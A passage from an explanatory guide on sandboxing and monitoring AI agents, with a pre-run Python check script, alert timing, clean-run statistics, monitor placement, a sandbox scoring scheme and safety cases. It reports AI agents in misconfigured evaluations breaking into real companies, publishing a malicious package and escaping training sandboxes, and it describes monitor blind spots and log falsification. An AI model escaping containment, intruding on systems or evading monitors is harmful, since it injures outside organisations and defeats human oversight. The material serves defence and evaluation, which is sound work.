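5. *Which devices can access memory directly?* For each one, ask what limits it and whether anyone has tested that limit.
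6. *Who checks the initial configuration, and how often?* A check at installation won't catch a change made six months later.
7. *What hardware do I share with other customers?* Ask for a measured leakage rate, then compare it with the size of the secret.
8. *Which services can both sides of the boundary reach?* Each of these needs its own evidence that it keeps its clients apart.
9. *Who outside the company can rerun the proof?* For the Nitro proof, a customer can ask whether the outside inspection that Amazon plans has happened and who did it.
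10. *What happens when the code changes?* If the vendor releases urgent updates before repairing the proof, ask how long customers run unverified code and whether anyone tells them.

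## Testing and monitoring the boundary

Proofs and vendors' written answers describe a boundary as designed. The boundary on a particular machine also depends on settings that people type in, copy from other machines and change in a hurry. The easiest way to check whether those settings work is to try the forbidden actions from inside the sandbox. CoSAI recommends doing this automatically before every agent run, much as programmers use unit tests to check individual functions.

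### Checks before the component starts

For the invoicing agent, the supervisor could run this script inside the sandbox and start the agent only if it finishes without an error.

```python
import os, socket

def connects(host):
    try:
        socket.create_connection((host, 443), timeout=3).close()
        return True
    except OSError:
        return False

def reads(path):
    try:
        open(path, "rb").close()
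        return True
    except OSError:
        return False

checks = [   # what to try, result, expected result
    ("supervisor's Git proxy", connects("git-proxy.internal"), True),
    ("outside server, by name", connects("probe.example.com"), False),
    ("outside server, by number", connects("203.0.113.10"), False),
    ("source code", reads("/work/invoices/invoice.py"), True),
    ("SSH key", reads("/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519"), False),
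    ("Docker control socket", os.path.exists("/var/run/docker.sock"), False),
]
failed = [name for name, result, expected in checks if result != expected]
if failed:
    raise SystemExit("Do not start the agent: " + ", ".join(failed))
```

Two of the six checks try something the policy allows. Without them, a sandbox with a broken network would pass every network check. The SSH key check would pass if its path were misspelt, because a file that doesn't exist can't be read. The team can catch such mistakes by first running the script on the developer's machine without the sandbox, where all four forbidden actions should succeed.

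The script tries to reach the outside server by IP address as well as by name, since a failed name lookup doesn't mean the connection itself is blocked. The server should belong to the team so that they can read its log. Some proxies accept a connection and then drop it, so only the server's log shows whether anything arrived.

To search for real credentials, the script would have to bring a copy of them into the sandbox. The supervisor already holds them, so it can search the sandbox's disk image and environment settings from outside. The check for management interfaces should cover Docker, the hypervisor's control port and the cloud provider's internal credential address. The tests should also try the forbidden actions through each of the agent's tools, because a sandbox around the shell may not cover the file-reading tool.

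Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers of its unreleased models to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to have the model look for weaknesses, first by reading the configuration and then by trying to get out. The model is told to stop and report if it succeeds. The attempt runs under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Testers should also confirm that each task is solvable, because agents with an impossible task tend to look for answers elsewhere.

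### Anthropic's unchecked evaluations

Anthropic adopted these rules after finding that nobody had made the basic network check. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The company began the review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and by the next day it had found six runs in which Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

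According to its prompts, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up. In four runs, Claude attacked a real company whose website shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the sixth, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

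Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until the review. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions either. Anthropic says checking every internet path beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have exposed the problem sooner. Trying to contact an outside server, as the script does, would presumably have revealed the open connection in seconds.

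In August, the company admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. It now tells testers to write "You should not access the internet" in their prompts instead of "You do not have internet access", which is false if the network turns out to be open. The new instruction still applies in that case.

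The July review missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic reported in September. The connection had therefore been open in at least one evaluation about six months before anyone noticed. The review had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of a connection, such as public network addresses, and had Claude read the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

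One partner had built all four evaluations. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the evaluation supply chain, and cites the publication's summer report of breaches at three AI labs that involved one vendor. A company that sends its model to a partner's sandbox should run its own checks there, because the partner may have misunderstood the requirements.

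Anthropic also examined recent evaluations run in its own sandboxes. It found no case of a model breaking through the boundary, but found several configuration mistakes that models had used. None of them led to damage outside the sandboxes.

### Alerts and logs during the run

A check at the start can't catch a rule that someone changes an hour later, so the supervisor should repeat the check during long runs. It should also watch for refused requests, because a component with a well-written policy seldom needs anything that the policy forbids. CoSAI recommends alerts for refused system calls, blocked connections and name lookups, refused requests for credentials, and any attempt to change the sandbox's settings. One blocked connection may come from a package looking for updates, but if forty agents each try once to reach the same blocked address, the attempts may have a common cause. Staff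 will see that pattern only if they compare alerts across runs.

The supervisor has to write these records where the component can't change them, ideally in a hash chain with a copy of the latest hash stored outside it, as Airlock does.

Alerts on blocked requests don't catch data theft through permitted services, because the log contains only successful, authorised requests. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect a tool's output before the main model reads it, and a small, fast model can do this inspection.

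#### How fast someone has to react

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the monitoring system OpenAI expanded after the July break-in. Classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which review the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

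An agent could therefore have about an hour before anyone stops it. That may be soon enough to interrupt the theft of a large model's weights, but too late to prevent faster harms. The malicious package in Anthropic's case was online for only about an hour, and an agent can send out a stolen key in less than a second.

Actual response times may be shorter. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system flagged September's escape from a training sandbox within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The September case is better evidence because OpenAI had already studied the July incident when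 it built the safeguards.

Anthropic now has a classifier for its high-risk evaluations that detects when a model aggressively probes its environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This can prevent the theft of a key, but each false alarm ends a legitimate task.

Monitors can also make the same mistake as the model they watch. When Anthropic tested several monitors on its first three incidents, the new blocking monitors reliably caught all three, and the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. Another set of monitors, which read the model's reasoning after a run, missed the case of the malicious package, accepting the model's statement that its surroundings were simulated. A record of outside connections would not have depended on what the model believed or claimed.

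People can dismiss correct alerts too. OpenAI's staff received warnings weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flagged training environments as false positives. A useful drill is to plant a harmless violation without telling the on-call staff and measure how long they take to stop the run.

### What clean test runs prove

Suppose a team runs the invoicing agent 300 times and finds no breach. If the boundary fails in a fraction `p` of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of `n` clean runs in a row is `(1 - p)^n`. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of `p` at which this chance falls to 5%:

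```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)
p ≈ 3/n   (for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about -3)
```

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A boundary that never fails in testing may have a true failure rate of zero, but one that fails on average once in 100 runs would still pass a test of 300 runs about 5% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 clean runs. At ten hours each, about the length of the shortest runs in Anthropic's incidents, those runs would take 300,000 hours, or 34 years on a single machine.

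The formula also assumes that the team notices every failure. If the team's review finds only half of them, the limit doubles, and 300 apparently clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 2%.

#### When runs are not independent

A mistake in a configuration is present in every run that uses it. Anthropic's July review found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but four of the six came from the same evaluation. The average is therefore a poor guide to the risk in any particular environment, which could be far higher where the network was open and close to zero where it was sealed. A team that does 300 runs in three environments has tested only three configurations, so the exact formula gives an upper limit of 63% on the share of faulty configurations.

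When agents share findings, one failure can lead to many. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a one in 10,000 chance of finding a gap. If they work separately, the expected number of breaches is 0.1. If the first to find the gap tells the others and they all use it, all 1,000 get through. The chance that at least one agent finds it is about 9.5%, so the expected number of breaches rises to about 95. OpenAI's agents exchanged notes in much the same way.

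Adapting attacks to earlier failures also matters. In the prompt-injection benchmark mentioned earlier, 100 adaptive attempts raised the success rate from about 0.1% to 5% or 6%. A team that tried each attack only once would badly underestimate the risk from a persistent attacker. Calculating the rate as if the attempts were independent would give 9.5%, which is too high, perhaps because every attempt fails in some test cases.

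An agent may also behave better when it recognises a test, and a newer model may find gaps that the tested one missed. After the first few hundred clean runs, more runs under the same settings therefore add little. Testers should probably vary the configuration instead, using the strongest model available and telling it to escape. They should also deliberately open a gap in a copy of the sandbox, because if the checks still pass, the earlier clean results meant very little.

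### Isolation against visibility

Companies often install endpoint detection software on their computers to monitor running programs for signs of an attack. When Anthropic offered Cowork to companies, their security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor what the agent was doing. The virtual machine that isolated the agent also blocked the software's view of it, so all of Cowork's activity appeared on the host as a single hypervisor process.

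As a partial remedy, Anthropic lets administrators export event logs from Cowork so that they can reconstruct events afterwards. Anthropic says this isn't equivalent to live monitoring. An agent that controls the program writing the logs could presumably also falsify them.

The choice of where to put a monitor involves a similar trade.

| Position | What it can observe | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
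| Inside the virtual machine | Each program, file and command | Anything an agent hides after taking over the guest kernel |
| At the supervisor and egress proxy | Each request that crosses the boundary | Work that stays inside, and encrypted content |
| On the host | Processor, memory, disk and network use | What the programs inside are doing |

For most builders, the supervisor is the best place to start monitoring, because the agent can't avoid it without breaking the boundary. A second monitor inside the virtual machine can add detail if it sends out each record as soon as it is made. An agent that later takes over the virtual machine can then stop new records but can't erase those already sent. However, this monitor needs its own connection, and the program that receives its records has to treat them as hostile input.

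gVisor is a compromise, because the operator can record system calls in the Sentry without installing anything in the container.

### Scoring a sandbox

The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, published in March 2026, is meant to make sandboxes comparable. According to TechRadar, it scores seven layers separately: computing isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. Each layer gets up to four points for strength and up to three for granularity, meaning how finely the user can set the limits. The strength scale is as follows, with examples from the invoicing agent.

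| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing enforces the limit | The prompt asks the agent to stay offline |
| 1 | The limit works only if the program cooperates | A setting tells programs to use a proxy |
| 2 | Outside software enforces it, but an operator can change it | An egress proxy is the only way out |
| 3 | The kernel enforces it and nobody can loosen it during the run | Landlock blocks the home directory |
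| 4 | The resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox | The microVM has no network card |

The project has scored 26 products and supplies a program for testing a real sandbox against its score. It also has rules for particular threats. For example, a sandbox counts as protected against data theft if its file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. Few products do well on every layer, so the project suggests combining several and taking the highest score for each layer.

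The separate scores reveal weak credential handling even when the hypervisor is strong. But taking the highest score when combining products can mislead. If one product protects files from shell commands at level 3 and nothing restricts the agent's file-reading tool, the combination scores 3 even though the tool can still read every file. A builder should list every route to a resource and use the lowest score among those routes.

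The rule for data theft is also too lenient. The original Cowork would probably have passed on all three layers, even though files could leave it through an approved domain.

A TechRadar article, written by someone who runs a company in this market, points out two omissions in the taxonomy. It has no layer for responses to a breach, such as stopping the agent automatically or replacing stolen credentials. It also scores whether logs exist and how well they resist tampering, but not how quickly a warning reaches a person. The article adds that the project based nearly all its scores on documentation instead of hands-on tests. Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations show why this matters, because on paper they had no internet access, which would have earned the top network score.

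He tried to score the sandbox in the Hugging Face incident from early public accounts, but couldn't complete most of the layers. He put the network boundary at about 2 and credentials at 0 or 1. Even a rough exercise like this can show a customer which questions a vendor hasn't answered.

### Safety cases for containment

A score summarises a sandbox's features but doesn't show whether they are enough for a particular model and task. Safety cases, long used in safety-critical industries, are meant to show this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

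OpenAI wants to apply the idea during training, before a model is deployed. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". It doubts that safety arguments about AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

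According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines ask developers to use versions of the model saved during training to repeatedly attack the sandbox, the research network and every service the model could access. They also call for storing transcripts where nobody can overwrite them, and for live monitoring that alerts someone and automatically pauses a dangerous run. The guidelines don't cover the use of a finished model.

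A containment case for a training run without internet access could combine these guidelines with the checks described above.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The list of openings is complete | An inventory of services, devices and credentials, compared with what a scan from inside finds | Someone adds a service during the run |
| Each opening enforces the policy | Results of the pre-run checks, and reports of attacks on each service | The attackers used a weaker model |
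| Agents can't contact one another | Failed attempts by pairs of agents to exchange a marker | Two agents can write to the same cache |
| A breach leads to a pause in time | Timed drills with planted violations | Staff have learned to ignore alerts |
| Investigators can reconstruct a failure | Complete transcripts that nobody can overwrite | Some tools leave no record |

The table does not include the claim that the sandbox is unbreakable, because no test could support it. If one of the first three claims is false, the harm is still limited as long as the fourth is true.

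According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage of development. It now believes frontier models can be trained responsibly only without live internet access. Teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents that should be isolated from them. The company says the Hugging Face incident showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone.

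The obvious weakness is that a company writes the case for its own training run and loses time and money if the run isn't approved. OpenAI says its internal Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but neither is independent of the company. An outside reviewer would need to see the failed tests as well as the successful ones, and ideally would choose some of the tests. Anthropic's agreement with METR shows roughly what such access could look like. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information, though METR is examining past failures rather than approving a future run.

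Training also changes the model that the safety case covers. A version saved in the first week may miss a gap in the boundary that the sixth-week version finds easily. The safety case should therefore list in advance the events that would invalidate it, such as a much stronger saved version, a new service on the network or a failed check. If one of these occurs, the run should stop until the developers have gathered new evidence.
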